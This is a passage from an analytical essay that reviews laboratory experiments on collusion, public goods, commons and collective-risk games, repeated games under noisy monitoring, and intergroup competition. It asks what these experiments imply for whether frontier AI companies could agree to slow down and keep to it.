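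Agreements that broke down rarely recovered. After the price had fallen below 99, it returned to 100 in the next round 19 per cent of the time in two-firm markets, 9 per cent in four-firm markets and 1 per cent in eight-firm markets, even though firms in all these markets could keep talking. If AI companies resemble these players, they would find it harder to restore a broken agreement than to keep one.

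The number of firms may matter less in other kinds of market. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) used a game in which firms choose quantities, so a small breach brings a small gain instead of the whole market. When firms could exchange written messages, having two, four or six of them made no significant difference. Which game is closer to frontier AI depends on whether a slightly better model takes most of the customers or only a few more.

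The kind of information firms exchange also seems to matter. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020) found that prices rose only slightly when firms could exchange hard information, roughly facts that others can rely on, but substantially when they could exchange soft information. If this carries over to AI companies, publishing data about their models should do less to encourage restraint than discussing what they intend to do.

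How players can punish a cheat may also matter. In an ordinary market game, a firm can only punish a cheat by competing harder, which also hurts the firms that kept their word. In *Collusion among Many Firms* (Roux and Thöni, 2015), players could aim a penalty at the cheat, and larger markets could then sustain collusion. An AI company that responds to a rival's breach by racing harder is like a firm in the ordinary game, because it would also punish every other company that had slowed down.

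The number of frontier AI companies, five or six leaders and a few close followers, is within the range these experiments cover. But every experiment fixed the number of firms in advance, whereas a slowdown by the leading AI companies would give others time to reach the frontier. By the formula above, going from five companies to ten would raise the continuation probability needed for cooperation from 0.8 to 0.9.

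### Larger stakes of the same kind

Sceptics often object that students can easily be generous when little money is at stake. Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2008) tested this in *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?* with 120 secondary-school pupils in Cape Town, who played a version of the four-player token game once without punishment and once with it. Half the pupils played for five times as much as the other half, and took home an average of 339 rand (then about $55), compared with 65 rand for the rest.

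Without punishment, pupils contributed 34 per cent of their tokens at low stakes and 33 per cent at high stakes. With punishment, they contributed 41 per cent at both levels. A smaller share of pupils paid to punish at high stakes (17 per cent, compared with 25 per cent at low stakes), but Kocher and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason. With only 60 pupils at each level, they could have missed a moderate effect of stakes on contributions or punishment.

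Other experiments do find that people cooperate less when more money is involved. In a trust game, one player sends money to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. *Does stake size matter in trust games* describes such a game in rural Bangladesh, where the share that people sent fell significantly as the stakes rose. Even at very large stakes, most senders sent a substantial fraction. Pooled analyses of stake-size experiments mainly cover games about dividing a sum of money, so their averages are only loosely relevant to social dilemmas.

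The cooperation data with the largest stakes come from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each secretly chose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists, who played for jackpots from £2.85 to about £100,000, averaging about £13,400.

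Overall, 53 per cent of finalists chose to split. They were unusually cooperative when the jackpot was small and less so as it rose towards the median of £4,300. Above that the rate levelled off, and around 45 per cent gave up a chance to take thousands of pounds from someone they had met that day.

Finalists also seem to have judged a jackpot by what it could have been. They were more willing to share a sum that most people would think large when it looked small next to the prizes possible earlier in the show. If executives think the same way, they will find it easy to give up gains that look small compared with the prize of leading the field, even when the sums are large by any other measure. They might then readily agree to share testing methods but still refuse to delay their best model.

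Cooperating was less risky on the show than in a real race. A finalist who expected the other to steal lost nothing by choosing to split, and looked decent on national television, whereas an AI company that pauses while its rivals carry on does lose something. The 45 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often people would cooperate for such sums if they stood to lose by cooperating alone.

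The finalists could talk before choosing, and those who promised to split were much more likely to do so. But van den Assem and colleagues found little evidence that finalists split more often when they had reason to expect the other to split. This counts somewhat against the idea that a credible promise from one company would lead another to show restraint. However, finalists were less likely to split with someone who had earlier tried to vote them off the show.

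### Stakes that change the game

These experiments raise the stakes without changing the structure of the choice. Suppose that in the token game a single act of free-riding causes permanent collapse, so that a free-rider earns 44 tokens once and 20 in every later round, instead of 32 in every round. Contributing is then worthwhile if the continuation probability is at least 0.5, because free-riding gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in every later round. This threshold would still be 0.5 if every token were worth a billion dollars.

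The answer changes if only one of the payoffs grows. If the lone free-rider earned 100 tokens instead of 44, the continuation probability would have to be 0.85, and at 200 tokens it would have to be about 0.93. An AI company that raced ahead while others held back could make a gain of this sort if a short lead let it train its next model faster or sign up customers who then stayed. The extreme case would be a prize that ended the game.

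Large losses can also change the game. Suppose any player who ends a round with fewer than 10 tokens has to leave. A player who pays when nobody else does ends the round with 8, so he loses the 12 tokens he gave up and whatever he would have earned in later rounds. A start-up that depends on its next round of investment may be in this position, but Alphabet, which has income from its search business, is not.

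There is some evidence that players take the length of the game into account, as this reasoning requires. Isaac and colleagues ran their ten-player game for 10, 40 and 60 rounds with experienced players. Contributions decayed more slowly in the longer games, which would be hard to explain if players were only learning to free-ride.

The small size of laboratory stakes is a weaker objection to the evidence than it first appears. Raising the stakes fivefold made no detectable difference to cooperation in Cape Town, and television jackpots reduced cooperation without eliminating it. But neither result is much evidence about a contest in which one side's gain from a breach grows faster than the value of continued cooperation, which is the most plausible way the stakes in AI differ.

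### Unequal players

Inequality makes it harder to decide who should give up what. In Ostrom's commons game, the group gained the most, 324 units, when its eight players put in 36 tokens in total. Suppose that four of the players hold 25 tokens and four hold 10. If they reach 36 by each putting in the same amount, each gains 40.5 units. If they each put in the same proportion of what they hold, the richer players gain about 58 units each and the poorer ones about 23. Both rules protect the resource, but the richer and poorer players each have a reason to call the rule that favors them fair.

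Discussion can settle such disputes. In *The Role of Communication in Resolving Commons Dilemmas*, Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994) gave some players in a commons game larger endowments than others. In one version the larger endowments were assigned by chance and everyone knew it. In another, players bid for them at auction and knew less about one another. Face-to-face discussion greatly improved the use of the resource despite the inequality. This is the most encouraging result on unequal players, although these groups did not have to worry that a poorer member might use its share to overtake a richer one.

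Tavoni and colleagues (2011) studied wealth and pledges together in *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*. Six players with €40 each had to pay a total of €120 into a common account over ten rounds. If they fell short, each had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money. In some groups, the experimenters fixed the first three rounds so that half the players paid nothing and kept €40, while the other half paid €4 a round and were left with €28.

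Without communication, five of ten groups with equal players reached the target, but only two of ten with unequal players did. When players could make non-binding pledges, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded. The unequal groups that succeeded were mostly those in which the richer players showed early on that they would pay more. For everyone to end up equal, the three richer players had to pay €20 each over the remaining seven rounds and the three poorer players €8 each, which exactly covers the missing €84. With only ten groups of each kind, the success rates are rough, but pledges seem to have helped unequal groups more than equal ones.

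In the climate game, the penalty for missing the target fell on the whole group, so rich and poor both wanted to meet it. Inequality raises a further problem when people cooperate only because the others might stop. Consider two players whose contributions the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Each token a player contributes costs him 0.2 after his share is returned, and each token the other contributes brings him 0.8. If the two hold the same number of tokens, cooperation can last as long as the chance of another round is at least 0.25. If one holds twice as many as the other, that chance must be at least 0.5. If he holds four times as many, another round must be certain, because otherwise the poorer player has too little to withdraw for the threat to deter him.

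In *Social Dilemmas among Unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019) generalise this reasoning. They show mathematically that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but that some inequality of wealth can help when one player's contributions are more productive. Suppose the experimenter multiplies one player's tokens by 1.8 and the other's by 1.4. With equal endowments, the less productive player needs a continuation probability of at least 0.33 to keep contributing. If the more productive player has one and a half times as much as the other, about 0.22 is enough for both. If the less productive player has one and a half times as much, that player needs at least 0.5.

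In one experiment, groups earned the most when the more productive players also had the larger endowments. When the less productive players had them, cooperation quickly broke down. So the effect of inequality among AI companies depends partly on whether the richest companies are the ones whose restraint does the most good.

### Leaders and laggards

New and dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, so a pause by the leader probably does more for safety than a pause by a company a year behind. The leader usually also has more money and computing power. By the reasoning of Hauser and colleagues, this combination favours cooperation, provided the leader is not so far ahead that it has nothing to fear from the laggards' response. The narrow gaps at the top of the field in 2026 suggest that no leader is that far ahead, at least among the leading American companies.

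The companies would still have to agree on terms, and most terms would benefit some companies more than others. A pause of equal length for everyone preserves the ranking, which suits the leader. A ceiling on capability restricts the leader first and gives the others time to catch up.

Kube, Schaube, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015) tested how players vote on rules of this kind in *Institution Formation and Cooperation with Heterogeneous Agents*. Players who would benefit unequally from cooperation had to approve a rule unanimously before it could bind them. They frequently rejected rules that ignored these differences, even though everyone earned less as a result. In the token game, a rule might make all four players contribute all their tokens, with each token returning 0.5 to two players and 0.3 to the other two. The favoured pair would earn 40 each and the others 24, compared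 with 20 for everyone without the rule. The results suggest that some players would turn down a gain of 4 tokens because the others would gain 20.

Laggards who refused an equal pause would be behaving much like the poorer players in these votes, but with a stronger reason. Those players were better off under the rule, whereas a laggard that accepts an equal pause may be giving up its chance to win.

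Leaders may be just as stubborn. *Standing united or falling divided?* (van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues, 2015) examines another television game, in which three contestants had to agree on who would get which of three unequal shares of a large sum. Contestants who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares, were less likely to give way and took home more. A company that has spent the most on reaching the frontier would probably regard its lead as earned and resist a ceiling that let others catch up.

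The climate game suggests a way around this: the richer side can offer early to carry more of the burden. Among AI companies, the leader could accept a stricter limit than it asks of the others, or stop first, but it would be giving up its lead. In the climate game, the richer players could pay more and end up level with the others without giving anyone a reason to cheat. If a leading AI company holds back while the laggards continue, more companies reach the frontier. If a race between two companies became a race among five, the continuation probability they would need would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 under the pricing formula.

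## Experiments with hidden defection and decisive payoffs

The pricing formula assumes that every firm sees a rival's price cut by the next round and that no firm can win the market permanently. AI developers can't count on either. A company can train a model for months before outsiders hear of it, and a large enough lead might leave its rivals with no way to retaliate. A two-player game shows how much each possibility weakens the case for restraint. Experimenters have also had people play games with unreliable information, known endings and shared disasters, and the players did not always behave as the theory predicts.

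### When restraint pays

In each round, two companies choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each earns 3, and if both race, each earns 1. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. After each round, the game continues with probability *d*. These payoffs and the prizes below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that each company holds back until it sees the other race, then races in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If both companies hold back throughout, each can expect to earn 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A company that cheats earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back earns at least as much when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At *d* = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and holding back earns an expected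 30, compared with 14 for cheating.

If cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds, where *k* = 1 is the case just described, the cheat collects 5 in each of those rounds and the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5. At *d* = 0.9, restraint survives a lag of six rounds (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

As a rule of thumb, restraint holds only if cheating is detected within about two-thirds of the time the companies expect the game to last. Two companies that expected to compete for five years could tolerate a lag of more than three years. A bigger temptation shortens the tolerable lag. If racing alone earned 9 instead of 5, restraint at *d* = 0.9 would hold only if the lag were two rounds or less.

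This assumes that the rival is also playing the grim trigger, but the rival might intend to race from the start. With a lag of one round, holding back earns 16 more than racing if the rival is playing the grim trigger, and 1 less if it races from the start. Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff if the company sees more than a 1-in-17 chance that the rival is playing the grim trigger. The required chance rises steeply as the lag grows.

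| Rounds before a cheat comes to light | Expected earnings from cheating (holding back earns 30) | Chance of a sincere rival needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 6% |
| 3 | 20.8 | 23% |
| 6 | 28.7 | 79% |
| 7 | 30.9 | no chance is high enough |

So a lag in detecting defection can make restraint depend on trust even when it is much too short to make restraint impossible. High trust, which is on Askell and colleagues' checklist, matters a great deal when companies can't see clearly what the others are doing, but little otherwise.

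A final prize undermines cooperation more. Suppose that a company racing alone also has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize *V* that ends the game. If cheating is detected immediately, the cheat expects 5 + 0.1*V*, plus a nine-in-ten chance of the 9 it would earn under retaliation, for a total of 13.1 + 0.1*V*. At *d* = 0.9, an honest company expects 30 from the whole game, so cheating has the higher expected payoff once *V* exceeds 169, which is between five and six times that amount.

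That threshold falls quickly as the game becomes more like a race. If the cheating goes unseen for three rounds and each round brings the same chance of winning, a prize of about 50 is enough. If detection is immediate but both companies keep a 5 per cent chance of winning in every round in which both race, about 66 is enough. The threat to race for ever is a much weaker deterrent in that version, because retaliation gives the cheat more chances to win. AI-race games usually include a prize for the winner, although their rules differ from these.

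Companies may also get false information about each other. Suppose each player's signal about the other is wrong one time in ten, both players see both signals, and both play the grim trigger. Even if neither cheats, each round has a 19 per cent chance of a false alarm, which sets off permanent retaliation. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, calculate that at *d* = 0.9 the players would keep only 37 per cent of the gains from cooperation. With the payoffs above, that is an average of about 1.74 per round instead of 3. To do better, players have to forgive, or at least wait for a second bad signal before they react.

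Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a more general limit on the strength of the incentives that players can create for one another. It depends jointly on how much the players value the future, how precise their information is and how much their payoffs vary. Whether companies are patient enough to cooperate therefore depends partly on how well they can observe one another.

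### Fining the wrong player

In the public-goods experiments described earlier, fines raised contributions when players could see exactly who had contributed what. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni made that information unreliable in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010). Their 192 participants played the four-player token game for ten rounds. After each round, every player saw a figure for each other player's contribution. Depending on the group, the figure was right always, nine times in ten, or half the time, and when wrong it was a random number. In most groups, players could then pay one token to take three from another player.

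Grechenig and colleagues found that players fined others on 25 per cent of occasions when half the figures were wrong, compared with 13 per cent when the figures were always right. The researchers had expected doubt to make players more reluctant to fine. Fines were somewhat smaller when the figures were less reliable, but players still handed out more punishment in total.

Groups with accurate figures and the power to fine achieved 56 per cent of the possible gain from the common fund. When half the figures were wrong, groups with the power to fine achieved 10 per cent and groups without it achieved 44 per cent. Players with the power to fine could have matched the 44 per cent by never using it, but did not.

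The results with one figure in ten wrong are more relevant to companies, which would rarely have to rely on information as bad as a coin toss. Contributions were only slightly lower, at 16.4 tokens compared with 16.8 under perfect information. But over the last five rounds the groups achieved only 44 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 69 per cent when the figures were always right, though this difference is only weakly significant. In later rounds the gains from fines usually start to exceed their cost, and a small amount of error seems to have prevented this.

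Ten rounds may be too few to judge the effects of punishment, as *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* showed for players with accurate information. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, therefore had 339 students play for 50 rounds in groups of three. Each player could put either all 20 tokens or none into the common fund, which returned half of each token to every member. In the groups with errors, the public record showed one contribution in ten as no contribution. Standard fines took three tokens for each token spent, while strong fines took six and had no upper limit.

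| Fines | Average contribution, accurate records | Net earnings, accurate records | Average contribution, 10% errors | Net earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Standard | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With errors and standard fines, players more than doubled their contributions but earned only 19.1 tokens a round, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Strong fines brought earnings back to about the level of groups without fines. The loss under standard fines is statistically significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regression but not in their simpler comparison of group averages, and each condition had only about 20 groups. I put more weight on the pattern than on the size of the loss, because Grechenig and colleagues found much the same pattern with different players and a different kind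 of error.

Players who contributed but were fined anyway became less likely to contribute in the next round. This was still true when their contribution had been recorded wrongly, but the drop was smaller, perhaps because they understood why others had fined them.

These results weaken the case that AI companies could police one another. A company that mistakes a rival's honest conduct for cheating and retaliates may drive away a cooperator, and this evidence suggests companies would readily retaliate on weak grounds. Mistakes would also be hard to correct if the retaliation were hidden. Ambrus and Greiner cite an experiment by Abbink and Sadrieh in which players saw contributions accurately but saw punishment with errors, and punished one another more. A company could easily conceal its role in some kinds of retaliation, such as lobbying against a rival or hiring away its staff.

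In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, errors sometimes made honest players look like cheats but never made cheats look honest. Among AI companies, a cheat who looks honest is the greater worry. Random errors also don't represent well a company that deliberately hides what it is doing, or information that arrives late.

Punishment can work better when a group decides on it by majority vote. *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) compares groups that voted on whether to punish a member with groups whose members punished individually. The voting groups cooperated more and earned more, even when the records contained errors, mainly because voting reduced the punishment of cooperators. An association of AI companies that had to agree before acting against a member would have the same safeguard, although a vote among five rivals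 might be less impartial than a vote among students.

Players do not always want a central authority. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let people move between groups with different sanctioning arrangements. The popularity of central sanctioning depended on how well players could observe one another's contributions and on whether players in other groups were fining cooperators. An authority that seldom acts may also achieve little. Sousa (2010) found that fines failed to promote cooperation when they were unlikely to be enforced.

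Better information would help with all of these problems, which is a reason to be interested in embedded evaluators, the outside inspectors some AI companies have promised to admit. But inspectors who are right 90% of the time may not be good enough if companies respond to each report with standard-sized fines.

### Noise without fines

When players can't fine each other and can only stop cooperating, errors do much less harm than the theory suggests. Grechenig and colleagues found that, without fines, contributions were almost the same whether the figures players saw were accurate (9.2 tokens) or wrong half the time (8.8).

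Aoyagi and colleagues tested this more closely in a two-player game with a 0.9 probability of continuing after each round. They assigned 206 participants to one of three conditions. Some saw exactly what the other player had done. Some saw a signal of the other player's action that was wrong one time in ten, and both players could see both signals. The rest saw only their own signal about the other player, so neither could know what the other had seen.

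The last condition ought to be by far the hardest. Suppose a player is confident his partner has been cooperating and receives a bad signal. The signal is probably an error, and his partner doesn't know he has received it. If he retaliates, he will probably start a feud over nothing, so he should ignore it. But if everybody ignores bad signals, nothing deters cheating. Theorists have found equilibria that avoid this problem, but they require players to randomise in precise proportions that nobody would expect a student to work out.

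In the last four matches, players cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds under perfect information, 58 per cent with shared noisy signals and 46 per cent with private noisy signals. Players under noise were slower to retaliate. Among players who had just cooperated, 41 per cent of those with perfect information cooperated again after learning that the other had defected, while 55 per cent of those with shared noisy signals did so after a bad signal. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude in the 2019 journal version that such changes in strategy reduce the effect of noise on players' earnings.

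This result qualifies the pessimistic findings of the fining experiments and supports the view that AI companies could restrain themselves without perfect knowledge of one another. People seem to make allowances for bad information when all they can do in response is stop cooperating, but too few when they can penalize someone directly.

It is less clear how far this leniency would carry over to AI developers. The payoffs made cooperation easy. With perfect information, a continuation probability of about 0.26 would in theory have been enough to sustain it, and the experiment used 0.9. There is much less room for leniency in a game near the threshold, such as one with a long detection lag or a large prize. The signals were also equally reliable for all players, and no player could make their own cheating harder to detect. A company that knows its rivals will overlook one suspicious sign has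 a reason to hide any others.

Other experiments disagree about whether noise raises or lowers cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues report that Fudenberg and co-authors also found more cooperation when they introduced a little noise, while an earlier study by Aoyagi and Fréchette found less cooperation as noise grew. Because of this disagreement, the effect of noise alone can't yet be generalized beyond the laboratory.

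### How the end of the game matters

In the theory of repeated games, the prospect of future rounds can sustain cooperation, and experiments mostly support this. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that continued at random with games that had a fixed number of rounds. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism, and the effect closely matched the theoretical predictions.

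Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that when the payoffs and the chance of another round made cooperation impossible to sustain in theory, players cooperated less as they gained experience, until they hardly cooperated at all. If a decisive prize puts AI developers in the same position, goodwill may prolong restraint, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to last.

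Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) surveys the field and pools data from many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperate more often when the theory allows it, but that alone does not lead most of them to cooperate. Cooperation rates are high only where cooperating is a good bet even for a player who is quite unsure of the other. In the two-company game with immediate detection, holding back at *d* = 0.5 makes sense only if the rival is certain to be sincere. At 0.6 an even chance of sincerity is enough, and at 0.9 a 6 per cent chance is enough. Somebody assessing a proposed pause should therefore ask whether it would survive a good deal of mutual suspicion, which is a tougher test than whether it could work in principle.

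In theory, a known final round should make cooperation unravel from the end backwards, as in the commons games of fixed length. If the two companies knew that they would play exactly ten rounds, a company that expected its rival to race only in round ten would earn 5 and then 1 by racing from round nine, compared with 3 and then 1 by waiting until round ten.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one in which people played many matches of fixed length. Initial cooperation varied with the length of the game and the payoffs, which would not happen if everyone reasoned backwards from the last round and so defected from the start. With experience, players came to cooperate until a particular round and then defect, and that round moved slowly earlier from match to match. Their simulations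 suggest that this unravelling could stay slow for a long time.

The frontier companies will not repeat their race thirty times with new partners, so they may never go through the slow breakdown of cooperation that comes with experience. That is a point in favour of restraint. However, companies can hire people who already know the backward reasoning that students have to learn by losing money.

This reasoning would apply to AI companies if they shared a belief about when the contest will be decided. As long as nobody knows, they are in something like the random-continuation game, where any round may be followed by another. If they all came to expect a decisive system in a particular year, they would have a final round and a reason to start racing before it. More precise forecasts of AI progress could therefore make restraint harder, even though they would help everyone else prepare.

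### Disasters that everyone would share

Large stakes may also encourage restraint. If racing risks a catastrophe that would ruin the companies along with everyone else, each company has a selfish reason to avoid it, and the problem becomes one of coordination.

Milinski, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, using the climate game that Tavoni and colleagues later adapted. Every group had six students with €40 apiece and a €120 target, but the chance of losing everything if the group missed the target was 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

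When failure carried a 90 per cent risk of losing the remaining money, a player who paid his €20 share and saw the group succeed kept €20, while a player who paid nothing and saw it fail could expect to keep €4. Five of ten groups reached the target, and the others came close. At 50 per cent, both amounts were €20, and one group of ten succeeded. At 10 per cent, no group did, as one would expect of players who cared about money, since a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36 if the group failed.

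So half the groups failed even when success was plainly in everybody's interest. The result at 50 per cent also calls for caution, because five of Tavoni's ten equal groups succeeded at the same level of risk, under slightly different rules and also without communication.

For AI, the probability that matters is the one the decision-makers believe. An executive who thinks racing has a 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster is in a different game from one who puts the chance at 10 per cent, and the second may refuse to slow down without being especially selfish. Persuading companies of the danger could therefore change their conduct in this kind of game, whereas Moir found that telling players about the best joint plan had little lasting effect in the ordinary commons game.

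The students in Milinski's experiment knew how much they had to contribute to avert disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied whether groups knew this. Groups of ten could make non-binding proposals and pledges before contributing. When they knew that 150 units would avert disaster, most groups coordinated well. Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units, cooperation collapsed.

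Uncertainty about the threshold can remove a player's financial incentive to contribute. Suppose that one unit costs a player €1 and that the disaster would cost each of the ten players €15. If the threshold is exactly 150 units and the account already holds 149, the last unit saves its contributor €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units, each extra unit in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who pays for the unit and €1.50 to the whole group, so the players are back in a public-goods game, where contributing benefits the group but loses the contributor money.

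Narrowing the range to 10 units raises the private value of an extra unit to €1.50, which makes it worth paying for again. With these numbers, the extra unit stops being worth paying for when the range exceeds 15 units. *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment that looked for such a dividing line and found one. Players often avoided the disaster when the uncertainty was small, but when it was large, free-riding became dominant and they almost inevitably crossed the threshold.

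I think this is the most damaging result in the section for the argument from laboratory games to AI companies. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be, or how little safety work its developer has to have done, before it becomes catastrophic, and informed people's estimates differ by far more than a few per cent. The experiments suggest that under such uncertainty, fear of a shared disaster will not hold companies back, even if they all believe in the disaster and exchange pledges to prevent it.

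Companies could agree on an artificial threshold, such as a limit on computing power or on what a model can do unaided, to give themselves something definite to coordinate on. But crossing that threshold would not itself cause a disaster, so the incentive to respect it would have to come from other companies or from governments, which raises the problems of detection and retaliation already described. Research that located the real danger more precisely would help directly, but the 2014 result implies that it might have little effect on behaviour until the remaining uncertainty became quite small.

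### Cooperating while competing for power

AI companies would have to cooperate on safety while competing for customers, money and influence. A laboratory game from Purdue University combines cooperation and competition. In *Evolution of cooperation in the indefinitely repeated collective action with a contest*, Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2023) recruited 388 people, who played in groups of two or four with a 90% chance of another round after each one.

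Each round had two stages. Players began with 60 points and decided whether to contribute 20.4 of them to a joint project. Those who contributed divided the proceeds. They then spent points in a contest for power, and each player's share of the next round's proceeds depended on how much they had spent compared with the other cooperators. In some groups, everybody had to spend exactly 10 per cent of their earnings on the contest, while in others players could spend as much as they liked.

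In one version, four cooperators produced 200 points. With equal power, each received 50 and ended the first stage with 89.6, compared with 60 for a player who had stayed out. Under the fixed rule, each cooperator spent about 9 points on the contest and was still far ahead. Where players could choose their spending, the equilibrium amount in Rosokha and colleagues' model is 0.9 × ¾ × 50, or 33.75 points each. That would leave a cooperator with less than 56 points, when he could have kept 60 by staying out of both the project and the contest. Since all four would spend the same amount, nobody would gain power. Askell and colleagues described the same kind of waste in a race to cut safety spending.

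Cooperation was much lower when players could spend freely, as the model had predicted. It also rose with the benefits of the project and fell as groups grew larger. Because the payoffs from cooperating were otherwise the same under free and fixed spending, comparing the two isolates the effect of letting players turn earnings into a larger share later. Ostrom's commons games did not include that option.

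Cooperation is probably harder to sustain among AI developers than it was in the Purdue experiment. A Purdue player who fell behind could recover by spending more in the next round, and nobody could win for good. The project was also closer to a joint venture than to a safety agreement, since players who stayed out received nothing from it, whereas AI companies that refused to slow down would still benefit from the others' restraint. Because both differences made cooperation easier in the experiment, its breakdown there is more informative than a breakdown in a harder game would have been.

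Players under the fixed 10 per cent rule still competed for power, but the rule kept the competition from using up the gains from working together. Limits on how AI companies compete, such as a cap on spending for the largest training runs, might protect cooperation on safety in a similar way. But the experimenters built the limit into the software, so the Purdue players did not have to agree on it, monitor it or punish anyone for breaking it.

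## Experiments in which groups, managers and officials decide

Almost all the players described so far decided alone, but at a frontier developer several executives, and probably a board, would have to agree to a pause. Experimenters have studied parts of this process by having groups play against groups, letting players hire others to decide for them, and recruiting executives and officials as players instead of students.

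### Groups against groups

Groups tend to treat other groups worse than individuals treat other individuals. The psychologist John Thibaut called this a discontinuity, because people who are friendly as individuals can be hostile as groups. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals and found that groups were generally more competitive.

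Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, had 398 students at the University of Southampton choose once between cooperating and competing in a game like the two-company game described earlier. Some believed they were playing another student. The others were told that they belonged to a group of about ten, which would play another group and decide by majority. These group members never met, and each chose alone. Even so, 74 per cent of them chose to compete, compared with 63 per cent of those playing as individuals. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it agrees with many earlier studies. In the ordinary version of the game, with the same payoffs for both sides, 69 per cent of group members and 43 per cent of individuals competed.

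One explanation is fear and another is greed. In the two-company game, fear is the wish to avoid being left with nothing, and greed is the wish to earn 5 instead of 3 by racing while the rival holds back. Groups may expect worse behaviour from their rivals than individuals do, and they may also care more about the extra 2.

Researchers have tried to separate fear from greed by pitting single players against groups of three, since a lone player facing a group should feel more fear and a group facing a lone player more greed. According to *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, cooperation in both cases was lower than in one-against-one games and higher than in three-against-three games, as expected if both motives were at work. Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, also found support for both motives, but they had stronger evidence that being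 in a group makes people compete than that facing a group does.

People may become greedier in groups for several reasons. Members can support one another in a selfish choice, or avoid personal blame because the group shares responsibility. They may feel obliged to put their own side first, or tell themselves that they are being selfish for their colleagues' sake. This last possibility gives reason to doubt that conscientious people will make safe companies. Wildschut and Insko cite research in which people prone to guilt competed less than others when they played as individuals, but more than others when they played for a group whose welfare was on their minds.

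### Answering to one's own side

Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) tested the sense of obligation directly in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*. They recruited 236 female students and seated them in cubicles, three on each side of a laboratory. Each student talked for a minute by video with the student opposite and then chose privately whether to cooperate or compete. The experimenters told some students that the three on their side were a group and would share their earnings. They also told half of the students that they would meet the others on their side afterwards to discuss what they had done.

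| Experiment | Condition | Individuals who competed | Group members who competed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildschut and Insko | Equal power, no talk | 43% | 69% |
| Wildschut, van Horen and Hart | Decision stays private | 17% | 26% |
| Wildschut, van Horen and Hart | Decision to be discussed with own side | 14% | 50% |

Expecting to answer for a decision roughly doubled competition among group members but had no detectable effect on individuals. The students' beliefs help to explain the difference. About half of the group members thought their colleagues wanted them to compete, whether or not they expected to meet those colleagues. Only those who expected a meeting competed at about that rate.

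Leaders also seem to compete more when they must answer to a group. In *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, by Pinter, Insko and colleagues, leaders who had to answer to their group were more competitive than both individuals and leaders who answered to no one. In bargaining studies, negotiators who must report back similarly make fewer concessions and reach fewer agreements.

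A chief executive reports to a board and investors, so these results suggest that a company would be less inclined to hold back than the person running it. But the students were guessing what their colleagues wanted. If a board made clear that it wanted safety put first, the same pressure might favour restraint, though nobody in the 2015 experiment received such an instruction.

### Which conditions widen the gap

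Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues identified four conditions that affect the gap between groups and individuals. The gap is wider when members decide jointly rather than separately, and when the two sides' interests conflict severely. Both conditions seem to apply to frontier AI companies.

The third condition is free communication between the two sides, which widens the gap between groups and individuals. This does not contradict the large gains from communication in Ostrom's commons games, because talk could help groups and still widen the gap by helping individuals more. But it does suggest that those gains, which came from people speaking for themselves, overstate what representatives of companies would achieve by meeting.

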